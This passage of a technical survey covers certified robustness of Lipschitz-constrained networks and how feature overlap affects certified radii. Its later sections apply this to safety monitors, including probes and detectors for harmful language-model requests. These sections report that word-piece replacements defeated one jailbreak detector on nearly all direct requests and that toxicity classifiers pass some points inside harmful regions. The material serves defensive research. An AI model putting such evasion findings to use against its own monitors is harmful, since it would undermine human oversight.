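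If a layer has more columns (n) than rows (m), the minimum of ‖W^T W − I‖_F² is n − m, and every matrix with WW^T = I reaches it. With 100 columns and 20 rows, one such matrix has 100 columns of length 0.45 spread evenly over the 20 dimensions. Another has 20 perpendicular columns of length one and 80 columns of zeros. Both have the same penalty, so the penalty does not favour the matrix without overlap (derivation). Whether the network keeps 100 overlapping directions or drops 80 of them depends on the rest of the loss.

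### Jacobian penalties

In *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018) penalised the sensitivity of the whole network instead of its layers. They trained a network normally, then continued training with a penalty on the Frobenius norm of its Jacobian, which contains the derivative of every class score with respect to every pixel. They measured robustness with DeepFool, an attack that searches for the nearest misclassified input by repeatedly treating the decision boundaries as flat. The last column gives the average size of the successful change relative to the norm of the image.

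| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Relative size of attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.08% | 0.207 |
| MNIST, Jacobian penalty | 98.44% | 0.342 |
| MNIST, penalty and adversarial training | 98.00% | 0.363 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 88.79% | 0.012 |
| CIFAR-10, Jacobian penalty | 89.16% | 0.034 |
| CIFAR-10, penalty and adversarial training | 88.49% | 0.060 |

Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass through the network per class, which is slow for datasets with 1,000 classes. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, estimated the Jacobian's norm from the gradient of one random combination of the scores. On MNIST, training took only about 1.3 times as long as without the penalty. The average norm fell from 32.9 to 1.1, while accuracy stayed at about 99%. The network also withstood projected gradient descent attacks better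 than an adversarially trained one.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, and they do not include certificates. Jakubovitz and Giryes derive a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, with the same form as a certified radius:

M(x) / (√2 ‖J(x)‖_F)

However, J(x) is the Jacobian at the input x, so the bound holds only if the scores stay linear up to the decision boundary. A certificate would need a bound on the Jacobian over the whole ball around x, but training penalises the Jacobian only at the training images.

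A lower norm also overstates the gain in robustness. In Jakubovitz and Giryes's MNIST experiment, the average norm fell more than fourfold, from 0.14 to 0.03, but the input changes DeepFool used to cause misclassification were only 1.7 times as large. Part of the fall may come from smaller scores, which do not move the decision boundaries.

A network can lower its Jacobian norm without reducing the overlap between its features. In a toy model with perpendicular features, nothing interferes, but the Jacobian still has nonzero diagonal entries. The network can reduce the penalty by shrinking every feature vector, which leaves the angles between them unchanged (derivation).

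For a classifier, the penalty leaves out the overlap between class gradients altogether. If g_k is the gradient of class k's score, the penalty depends only on the lengths of the g_k, but the sensitivity of the gap between two classes is

‖g_k − g_j‖² = ‖g_k‖² + ‖g_j‖² − 2 g_k · g_j

For two gradients of length one, the local sensitivity of the gap is 1 if their inner product is 0.5, 1.41 if they are perpendicular, and 2 if they are opposite. For a given margin, positive overlap between these gradients therefore makes the classifier more robust, and a penalty that forced them to be perpendicular could make it less robust (derivation).

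Jakubovitz and Giryes also tested an existing penalty on the differences g_k − g_j, which does account for this overlap. It did worse than the plain Jacobian penalty, with a relative attack size of 0.300 on MNIST and 0.021 on CIFAR-10.

### Perpendicular weights and overlapping features

If an orthogonal layer Q receives activations with feature directions w_i, it turns them into Qw_i, and

(Qw_i) · (Qw_j) = w_i^T Q^T Q w_j = w_i · w_j

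The interference matrix G is therefore the same before and after the layer. Features that overlap by 0.5 at the layer's input still overlap by 0.5 at its output, even though the columns of Q are exactly perpendicular (derivation).

This holds only if the layer does not reduce the number of dimensions. Luo and colleagues point out that a matrix with fewer rows than columns can have perpendicular rows of length one and a Lipschitz constant of 1, but still maps some directions to zero. Such a layer can make perpendicular features overlap. For example, projecting three perpendicular features of length one onto a suitable plane gives three directions 120 degrees apart, each of length 0.82 (derivation).

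The result is in superposition but fully certified. If a classifier reads the three features back through W^T, the whole map has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the certified radius is 0.71 when one feature is active at strength 1, as in the earlier triangle example (derivation).

Activation functions can change the overlap, but a Lipschitz bound limits how. Two unit-length features that overlap by c are √(2 − 2c) apart when each is active alone. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 cannot increase that distance, so it can make the features perpendicular only by shrinking them to a length of at most √(1 − c), which is 0.71 for an overlap of 0.5. Positive overlap therefore reduces signal strength, and later layers cannot recover the loss (derivation).

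A layer can remove negative overlap between two features without shrinking them or raising its Lipschitz constant above 1. Suppose one number x represents one feature when positive and another when negative. MaxMin applied to the pair (x, 0) returns (x, 0) when x is positive and (0, x) when it is negative, so the two features become perpendicular and keep their full length. A ReLU layer can do the same by computing ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), but the product bound on its Lipschitz constant is then 1.41 (derivation).

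Prach and Lampert computed J^T J for one layer of a trained AOL network. Most diagonal entries were close to 1 and most off-diagonal entries were close to 0, which confirms that the layers are almost orthogonal. Another architecture had some off-diagonal entries that were clearly nonzero. These entries compare the layer's input coordinates, so they don't show how much the features overlap.

### LipNeXt

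Having to keep matrices orthogonal has made large certified networks hard to train. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) describes networks with up to two billion parameters and a Lipschitz constant of 1.

Each LipNeXt block first adds a learned signal that encodes position in the image. It multiplies the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts some channels by one pixel, and multiplies by R^T and another orthogonal matrix. It then adds a bias and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs' activations. After the last block, a pooling step computes the Euclidean length of each channel over all positions.

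The shifts replace convolutions. If the image is at least about twice as wide as the filter, as it usually is, a convolution applied to a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its filter has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1 (derivation). Such a filter just shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. Hu and colleagues state this theorem without the condition on width, but their proof has a gap, and their version fails for filters as large as the image. For example, the filter (−1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) preserves all distances on a ring of four positions.

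Shifting a quarter of the channels worked best, with a clean accuracy of 85.0% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell to 79.0% when every channel was shifted. Without any shifts it fell to 62.2%, because the network could no longer combine information from different positions.

The second change is in the optimiser. An ordinary gradient step would make an orthogonal matrix X slightly non-orthogonal. Hu and colleagues instead multiply X by exp(A), where A is a small matrix with A^T = −A. The exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal, so X stays orthogonal.

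Computing the matrix exponential exactly is slow, so LipNeXt approximates it with I + A + A²/2 for the smallest steps. This approximation can lengthen a vector by at most about two parts in ten million per step (derivation). Once per pass through the data, LipNeXt removes the accumulated error by replacing X with the nearest orthogonal matrix. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%. Brau and colleagues caution that LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic, so whether its Lipschitz constant is valid depends on rounding throughout the computation.

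The next table gives results without extra training data. For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius.

| Dataset | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 36/255 | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | 57.4% | 36/255 | 44.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 36/255 | 35.0% |
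| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 36/255 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 41.0% | 1 | 22.4% |

These radii are small. On a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation of length 36/255 spread evenly over all 3,072 values changes each one by about two thirds of a brightness level (derivation).

### Comparing the layers

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 has risen from about 58% for a 2019 orthogonal convolutional network to 73% for LipNeXt. The table gives certified accuracy at three radii. SLL is the skip layer of Araujo and colleagues, and its figures are their corrected results.

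| CIFAR-10 network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

AOL is far behind BRONet on clean images but ahead at the largest radius. The networks differ in size, architecture and training loss, so this does not show which layer is better. In particular, the margin that the loss asks for has a large effect. Prach and Lampert varied it in a small AOL network:

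| Margin setting, relative to the main one | Clean | 36/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 79.8% | 45.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| 1/4 | 77.4% | 63.0% | 33.0% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 70.4% | 62.6% | 47.9% | 22.2% |
| 4 | 59.8% | 55.5% | 46.5% | 30.8% |

AOL's lead at 108/255 may therefore come from a larger training margin.

A fairer comparison, which Hu and colleagues reproduce from Lai and colleagues, uses networks of 59 to 83 million parameters trained with generated images. It omits AOL but includes SLL, which uses a generalised form of AOL's rescaling. At 36/255 on CIFAR-10, SLL reached 76.8% and block reflectors reached 78.3%, and all seven types of layer were within about two percentage points of each other. At 108/255, SLL reached 53.3% and block reflectors reached 54.5%.

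Lip-reg, one of the seven, penalises an estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant during training instead of forcing its layers to be orthogonal, and it reached 78.1%. Exact orthogonality therefore seems to matter less for certified accuracy than a small overall bound, provided the final bound is sound.

### What certification costs

Rescaling a network's scores does not change its predictions, so in principle a network can have a Lipschitz constant of 1 without losing accuracy. Accuracy falls because the network must also have large margins and use only layers whose product bound is small (derivation).

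The AOL results fit this explanation. Prach and Lampert trained a simple unconstrained convolutional network that reached 83.4% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and had a certified accuracy of 0% at every radius tested. The small AOL network's clean accuracy was 3.6 percentage points lower than this baseline with the smallest margin setting and 13 points lower with the main setting. The architectures also differ, so the constraint may not account for the whole 3.6 points.

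LipNeXt's 85.0% is better than that simple baseline, but much worse than the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers. The gap is larger on ImageNet, where ordinary classifiers passed 80% years ago and LipNeXt reaches 57.0%. Training for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255 lowers accuracy by another 16 points. Hu and colleagues did not train a LipNeXt network without the orthogonality constraint, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the constraint and how much from the rest of the design.

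Widening the network recovers some of the lost accuracy. On 400 ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped less. At a fixed width, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.9% with 64, then stayed about the same with 128. Among networks with one billion parameters, 32 layers worked best. These gains are compatible with the law of robustness, but the experiments did not test whether the networks were close to its lower bound on L.

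On small datasets, a larger network can also overfit. Quadrupling LipNeXt's parameters on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but reduced certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points. Adding generated images to the training data solved this problem. With these images and 512 million parameters, LipNeXt reached 92.7% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 81.7% at 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

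Extra training data can make up for a much smaller model. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, reached 40.7% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 36/255 when trained with generated images, half a point below the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt trained without them. Brau and colleagues cite later work by Prach and Lampert in which doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. Each further gain of that size requires doubling the data again, so they doubt that the gains can continue indefinitely.

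### An experiment that would separate overlap from the Lipschitz constant

Hu and colleagues, Prach and Lampert, and Araujo and colleagues report certified accuracy but do not measure feature overlap. The toy-model studies measure overlap, but in networks without a fixed Lipschitz bound. Testing whether overlap itself matters for certificates would require varying it while holding the Lipschitz bound constant.

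The linear toy classifier would be a good place to start, because its exact radii are known. Suppose it has ten classes, one of which is active at strength 1, and the map from inputs to scores always has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The theory predicts these radii (derivation):

| Dimensions | Arrangement of the ten classes | Exact radius | Radius certified from the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Perpendicular | 0.71 | 0.71 |
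| 9 | Regular simplex | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 5 | Five opposite pairs | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 2 | Evenly spaced in a plane | 0.14 | 0.03 |

This comparison changes both the number of dimensions and the overlap, so a second set of networks should keep ten classes in five dimensions and vary only the angles. For tight frames, raising the largest signed overlap from 0 to 0.2 should reduce the certified radius from 0.35 to 0.28 (derivation).

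The same design would work for photographs. One could fix the class directions of the last layer in a chosen arrangement, place layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 before it, and train several networks per arrangement with the same data, parameter count and target radius. One would then measure certified accuracy, accuracy under attack, and the overlap between SAE features in the earlier layers. If certified accuracy fell as the largest signed overlap rose, overlap would be a useful target for certified training. But certified accuracy might stay the same, because the earlier layers can learn to place images farther from the decision boundaries.

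A simpler first test would be to train SAEs on LipNeXt networks of different widths. This would show whether the wider networks have fewer features per dimension, or add features in proportion to their width while certified accuracy rises.

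## Applied cases: guarantees for safety-critical behaviour

The certified networks in the previous section classify photographs, and their guarantees concern small changes to pixels. A guarantee about safety-critical behaviour has to connect a proof of this kind to events in the world, such as a surgeon overlooking a growth or a language model helping someone write malware.

### From a certified radius to a claim about behaviour

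A certified radius supports a claim about behaviour only if three conditions hold. The perturbations covered by the proof must include the changes that could cause harm in practice. The certified output must capture the behaviour that matters, and the prediction must be correct.

Some networks mark polyps, growths on the bowel wall, in endoscope images. A certificate that such a network is robust to small pixel changes does not cover glare, a smeared lens or an unusual camera angle. It applies to the network's pixel labels, but the behaviour that matters is whether the surgeon notices the polyp. If the network misses a polyp in the original image, the certificate guarantees that it will also miss the polyp in every image within the certified range of pixel changes.

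The same conditions apply to a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations to detect harmful requests. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.1-8B scored 83% to 99% on three benchmarks by F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false detections. The paper leaves adversarial robustness to future work.

However, a probe's score may not capture the behaviour. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) points out that similar language can describe deploying malware and analysing it during an authorised response to an attack. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes also wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. Certifying the prediction for one of those prompts would guarantee that the false alarm persists within the certified radius. The probes' decision thresholds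 also failed to transfer between datasets, and moving the threshold changes every margin and therefore every certified radius.

### From activations to text

A language model's users can change its activations only through the text they type. A certified radius in activation space therefore gives a guarantee about text only when combined with a bound on how far the permitted edits can move the activations.

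*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certificates for BERT-tiny, a very small language model, that allow every value of a word's embedding, the vector that represents the word as input to the network, to change by 0.001 to 0.002. The closest two of the 30,522 embeddings in the vocabulary are 0.030 apart, and the median distance to the nearest neighbour is 0.106. The certificates therefore cover attacks on the embeddings themselves but do not cover replacing any word with another.

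The second bound is harder to find for a probe on a later layer. Changing one word alters the activations at its own position and, through attention, at other positions, so the bound has to cover every layer between the input and the probe.

Some researchers avoid this problem by certifying robustness to a number of edits. *CluCERT* (2025) does so with randomised smoothing. According to Brau and colleagues, Abad Rocamora and colleagues bound a text classifier's Lipschitz constant with respect to edit distance, which lets them compute such a certificate with one run of the classifier.

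The number of edits to a prompt is a poor measure of how much its meaning changes. Changing one word can turn a question about how to treat a poisoning into one about how to cause it, and a classifier with a certified radius of one word would have to give both questions the same label. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) states that if two edits can make a safe prompt unsafe, the correct radius is at most one.

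*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes checking a declared, finite list of edits instead. Some edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym, should preserve the meaning, while others, such as adding a negation, should change it. A good encoder's output changes little under the first group and a lot under the second. Checking the second group rules out an encoder that maps every text to the same vector, which would be perfectly stable but useless.

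Another approach is to certify a whole region of activation space. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins and Ekka (2026) drew boxes around the representations of known harmful prompts and checked whether a classifier flagged every point inside. The check is exact and fast because the classifier's last step is a weighted sum followed by an increasing function, so the lowest score in a box is at the corner with the lower edge for each positive weight and the upper edge for each negative one. For all three toxicity classifiers they trained, every box contained points that the classifier passed as harmless. Some of those points may correspond to no possible text, so the result does not show that a harmful prompt would get through. The method does not use a measure of interference.

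### Polyp detection and street scenes

The vision case has the most complete guarantee. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built networks that classify every pixel of an image and have a known Lipschitz constant. Each pixel has its own margin and therefore its own certified radius.

They then bound how many pixels an adversary can change at once. An attack of length ε can move the scores of all pixels together by at most Lε. To flip a pixel with radius R, the adversary must move that pixel's scores by at least LR. Since different pixels have separate scores, the squares of these movements add up, so the radii of the flipped pixels must satisfy

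Σ R² ≤ ε²

Sorting the pixels by radius and adding them up from the smallest gives the largest number that could flip. For example, if 1,000 pixels each have a radius of 0.05, an attack of length 0.1 might flip any one of them but no more than four at once (derivation).

On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, the network's certified pixel accuracy was 81.8% at ε = 0.1 and 77.3% at ε = 0.17. Each 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image took about 0.1 seconds. Randomised smoothing of an ordinary network certified 83.1% and 84.8%, but took about a minute per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of failure.

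Massena and colleagues used endoscope images for the safety-critical scenario and certified the false negative rate, the share of polyp pixels that the network misses.

| Attack length ε | Largest possible false negative rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61.2% |
| 0.2 | 76.8% |
| 0.3 | 87.1% |

At ε = 0.1, the network is guaranteed to mark at least 39% of the polyp pixels on average. The other 61% includes pixels that the network misses without any attack, and the bound may be pessimistic because the adversary may be unable to produce the score changes that the bound allows for. Marking 39% of a polyp might be enough to alert a surgeon, but because the guarantee is an average over images, the network could still miss some polyps entirely.

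These attacks are also very small. On a colour street scene of the size above, rounding each value to one of 256 brightness levels typically changes the image by a length of about 2, which is twenty times the smaller certified radius (derivation). The certificate covers the worst possible direction, but few disturbances from a real camera are small enough to fall within that radius.

The false negative rate can be calculated only on a test set, because the calculation requires the correct labels. During an operation, the system can certify only that its predictions are stable. The certificate depends on margins and a Lipschitz constant obtained partly from orthogonal layers. Massena and colleagues do not use the overlap between features.

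### BlockCert

Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, aims at guarantees for language models whose parts someone has extracted or edited. The method replaces each block of a transformer with an explicit copy and records how far the copy's output differs from the original's. A theorem then combines the errors of the individual blocks into a bound for the whole model:

‖F̂(x) − F(x)‖ ≤ Σ_i ε_i Π_{j>i} L_j

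F is the original model, F̂ is the one built from copies, ε_i is the largest error in block i, and L_j is the Lipschitz constant of block j. Each error can grow in every later block, so the constants multiply. If there are two blocks, each with an error of 0.01, and the second has a Lipschitz constant of 3, the bound is 0.01 × 3 + 0.01 = 0.04.

Andric proved this theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The theorem assumes that the errors and constants hold for every possible input, but the errors used in the experiments are only the largest values measured on a few short prompts. The constants combine a certified local bound for the MLP part of a block with a weight-based estimate for attention, and weights alone do not bound attention on unrestricted inputs. Andric therefore describes the block certificates as empirical evidence and the guarantee for the whole model as conditional.

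Even if the constants are valid, the bound is far too loose to use. Andric lists the constants for five of the 22 blocks of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and they range from about 160,000 to 600,000. If all the other blocks have constants at least as large as the smallest of these, the first block's error of 0.002 alone adds more than 10¹⁰⁶ to the bound (derivation), whereas the largest error Andric observed in the whole model was 2.13.

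The small measured errors are also less informative than they may seem, because the copied blocks in these experiments have the same architecture and weights as the originals. The errors reflect only numerical differences between two programs.

Andric also tried an edit meant to make TinyLlama refuse harmful requests. Scaling the output of one MLP layer down to a third raised refusals from zero to three on 12 harmful prompts and did not affect the answers to 12 benign ones. Andric counted refusals with a keyword search. The edit changed the final activations by up to 42, while the theorem's bound with the constants above is more than 10³¹ (derivation). The same kind of edit in three blocks of Llama-3.2-3B produced no refusals.

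BlockCert compares two models on the same input, so its bound is not a certified radius. The calculation does not involve interference either, because a block's constant depends on the size of its weights and Andric does not identify any features.

### A detector with a contraction constraint

Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, certifies a classifier that reads a text word by word. It keeps a short list of numbers, its state x_t, and updates it with each word embedding u_t:

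x_t = A x_{t−1} + B u_t

The final score is a weighted sum of the last state and the last embedding. An adversary may change every value of every embedding by up to δ. These changes accumulate in the state, so the proof has to bound how much of an earlier change remains after each update.

Thapliyal limits it through the largest absolute row sum of A, written ‖A‖∞. If this is below 1, no state value can ever move by more than

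δ‖B‖∞ / (1 − ‖A‖∞)

however long the text is. A penalty during training pushes ‖A‖∞ below 1. In the experiment it ended at 0.999, compared with 1.091 without the penalty. Over 64 words, the bound on the accumulated change is then about 62 times the change from a single word, instead of about 2,900 times (derivation).

The certified classifier is a toy model with eight state values, trained to detect toxic comments. The table shows the share of correctly classified comments with certified predictions.

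| Change per embedding value, δ | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.0005 | 36.9% | 9.7% |
| 0.001 | 25.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.002 | 12.7% | 0% |

The penalty helps, but a δ of 0.0001 is well below the average distance between a word and a misspelling of it. Thapliyal attributes the low shares mainly to small margins, which average 0.14 for toxic comments.

The proof does not apply to the detector of harmful requests, which is a different, nonlinear network. It takes as input the token embeddings of Mamba-130M, a small language model. It detected every harmful request in JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful behaviours, under six fixed styles of attack. A linear probe on the average embedding did as well or better on every detection measure. The next table compares the two detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher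 than a randomly chosen benign one.

| Benchmark | Detector | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| AdvBench | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| HarmBench | 0.947 | 1.000 |

At its default threshold, the detector also flagged 56% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. With a higher threshold, it flagged only 1% of them and still caught 99% of harmful prompts.

The attacks on this detector show that robustness in embedding space may not imply much robustness to changes in the text. A gradient attack that moved the embeddings by a total distance of up to 0.5 failed on all 20 prompts and barely changed the average score. Replacing up to ten word pieces defeated the detector on 28 of 30 direct requests without access to the gradients, and on all 30 with access. Neither version of the replacement attack worked on requests wrapped in a longer template such as a role-play.

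The probe is linear, so the exact certificate for linear features applies to it. Both the probe and the detector can therefore be certified, although Thapliyal argues that certification is the detector's advantage. Averaging the embeddings does not weaken the probe's certificate, because if every value changes by at most δ, the average also changes by at most δ (derivation).

The probe allows an exact certificate for text. Its score is an average of one value per word piece, plus a constant, so one can calculate the largest drop that a replacement at each position could cause. Adding these drops from the largest down gives the smallest number of replacements that changes the decision. For example, suppose a prompt has 20 word pieces, its score is 1.1 above the threshold, and no replacement can lower a piece's value by more than 4. Each replacement then lowers the score by at most 0.2, so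 at least six are needed to change the decision (derivation). Such a certificate would not show that the flagged request is harmful, and the probe ignores word order.

This is the only one of these cases in which something like interference matters. The off-diagonal entries of A count towards the row sum, but they describe how much one state value affects another, not overlaps between feature directions. The detector of harmful requests has a diagonal A, so its off-diagonal entries are already zero.

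The row sum is also a cruder measure than Thapliyal suggests. Thapliyal treats ‖A‖∞ < 1 as the exact condition for certifying a classifier. But if A is a 45-degree rotation scaled by 0.9, its absolute row sums are 1.27, so the calculated interval grows without limit even though A shortens every vector by 10% at each step. The toy classifier's score is a weighted sum of all the embedding values in the text, so an adversary can shift it by up to δ times the sum of the absolute weights. This bound gives a tighter certificate without any condition on the row sums (derivation).

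### Probabilistic certificates for language models

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, certify a weaker property, stability under random changes such as typos, invisible characters and different prompt templates. They found that such changes often shift a model's internal values in a consistent direction, so the average over many variants of a prompt differs from the value for the original. They call this shift a bias.

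One of their bounds applies to any part of a model with Lipschitz constant γ. Suppose its d inputs change independently and at random by at most c each. With probability at least 1 − φ, its output then moves on each of N given examples by no more than

C + cγ√(2d ln(2N/φ))

where C is the largest bias. If distances are Euclidean, however, the ordinary Lipschitz bound is always better. The whole change has length at most c√d, so the output can move by at most cγ√d, even if an adversary chooses the change. For d = 4,096, N = 100 and φ = 0.1, the probabilistic bound is 250cγ plus the bias, while the ordinary one is 64cγ (derivation).

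Zhou and colleagues' second kind of bound uses the measured variance of the output and needs no Lipschitz constant. They certify a classification only if the margin exceeds the average shift by enough that at most 10% of random variants should change the answer. They also trained a simple linear correction that subtracts the predicted bias. The table gives the average share of prompts they could certify with the variance-based test.

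| Model | Template changes: before | After correction | Text changes: before | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 7.9% | 17.4% | 20.7% | 29.5% |
| Olmo | 8.9% | 36.4% | 8.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen | 9.4% | 55.7% | 32.4% | 63.8% |

The model classified random variants of the certified prompts almost perfectly, but the correction lowered accuracy on unaltered prompts by 1% to 16% on average, depending on the model and the kind of change.

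These certificates suit a system whose users make ordinary mistakes, but they do not protect against an adversary, who can search for the 10% of variants on which the model may fail. They do not involve feature interference. An optional "Gram penalty" limits how much the correction changes unaltered prompts, and is unrelated to the angles between feature directions.

### A certificate of interference

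Javidnia (2026) certifies a lower bound on interference in *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*. Most of the paper concerns whether feature dictionaries learned in different contexts fit together. For the interference result, Javidnia grouped activations from one layer of Llama 3.2 3B into 128 clusters and trained separate dictionaries for 40 of them.

Each pair of dictionary entries receives a weight, which is large if the model's prediction error responds to the two in a related way. Javidnia then picks k entries whose weights with each other are all at least τ, projects them onto the r directions in which the cluster's activations vary most, and rescales them to length one. The weighted sum of their squared overlaps is then at least

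τ(k²/r − k)

The proof is the frame-potential argument from the first theory section, applied to k features in r dimensions. For 20 entries in five dimensions and τ = 0.1, the minimum is 0.1 × (80 − 20) = 6.

The bound was positive in 34 to 36 of the 40 clusters, depending on the settings. It was positive in 38 clusters for Qwen 2.5 3B and in all 40 for Gemma 2 2B. The measured interference never fell below the bound, as the theorem requires, and was typically three to eight times as large.

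This proves that some of the projected entries overlap, but not that they overlap in the layer itself. The layer has 3,072 dimensions and the dictionaries had at most 512 entries, so all the entries could be perpendicular before the projection (derivation).

A robustness certificate requires an upper bound on how strongly the output responds to a change, which a lower bound on interference cannot provide. The lower bound also does not prove that a network is fragile, since the toy classifier with three directions in a plane has overlapping features but no adversarial examples.

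### Could overlap make such guarantees stronger?

Using feature overlap helps most with a monitor that reads one safety-relevant feature, because the per-readout constant for that feature can be much smaller than the constant for the whole layer. Isolating a few features in a wide layer also has little effect on the others.

Suppose someone has proved that no permitted edit to a text can change any feature's activation by more than 0.05. If the monitored feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.1 each, as in the earlier example, its absolute row sum is 11 and its readout can move by up to 0.55. That is too much to certify with a margin of 0.5. If training removes the overlaps, the readout can move by at most 0.05, which is well within the margin. Measuring the overlaps would also show which other features need tight bounds (derivation).

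The argument requires knowing all the features, and current dictionaries do not capture them all. Suppose an SAE explains 90% of the squared length of an activation vector of length one. The unexplained part has length 0.32, and if an attack reverses its direction, a unit-length readout can move by 0.63. This exceeds the margin of 0.5 even if the known features do not overlap (derivation). A proof would also have to bound the unexplained part, and training an SAE on ordinary text does not give a bound that holds for adversarial text.

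The bound of 0.05 is an even larger obstacle, because it has to hold after the change has passed through all the earlier layers. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. In the example with 100 features in 20 dimensions, removing the overlap from one readout makes its certified radius 2.24 times as large, but by Andric's estimates, a single TinyLlama block reduces the provable radius by a factor of more than 100,000. Reducing overlap is therefore more likely to help a detector that reads the embeddings directly, or one behind a few layers with small known constants, than a probe deep inside a current language model.
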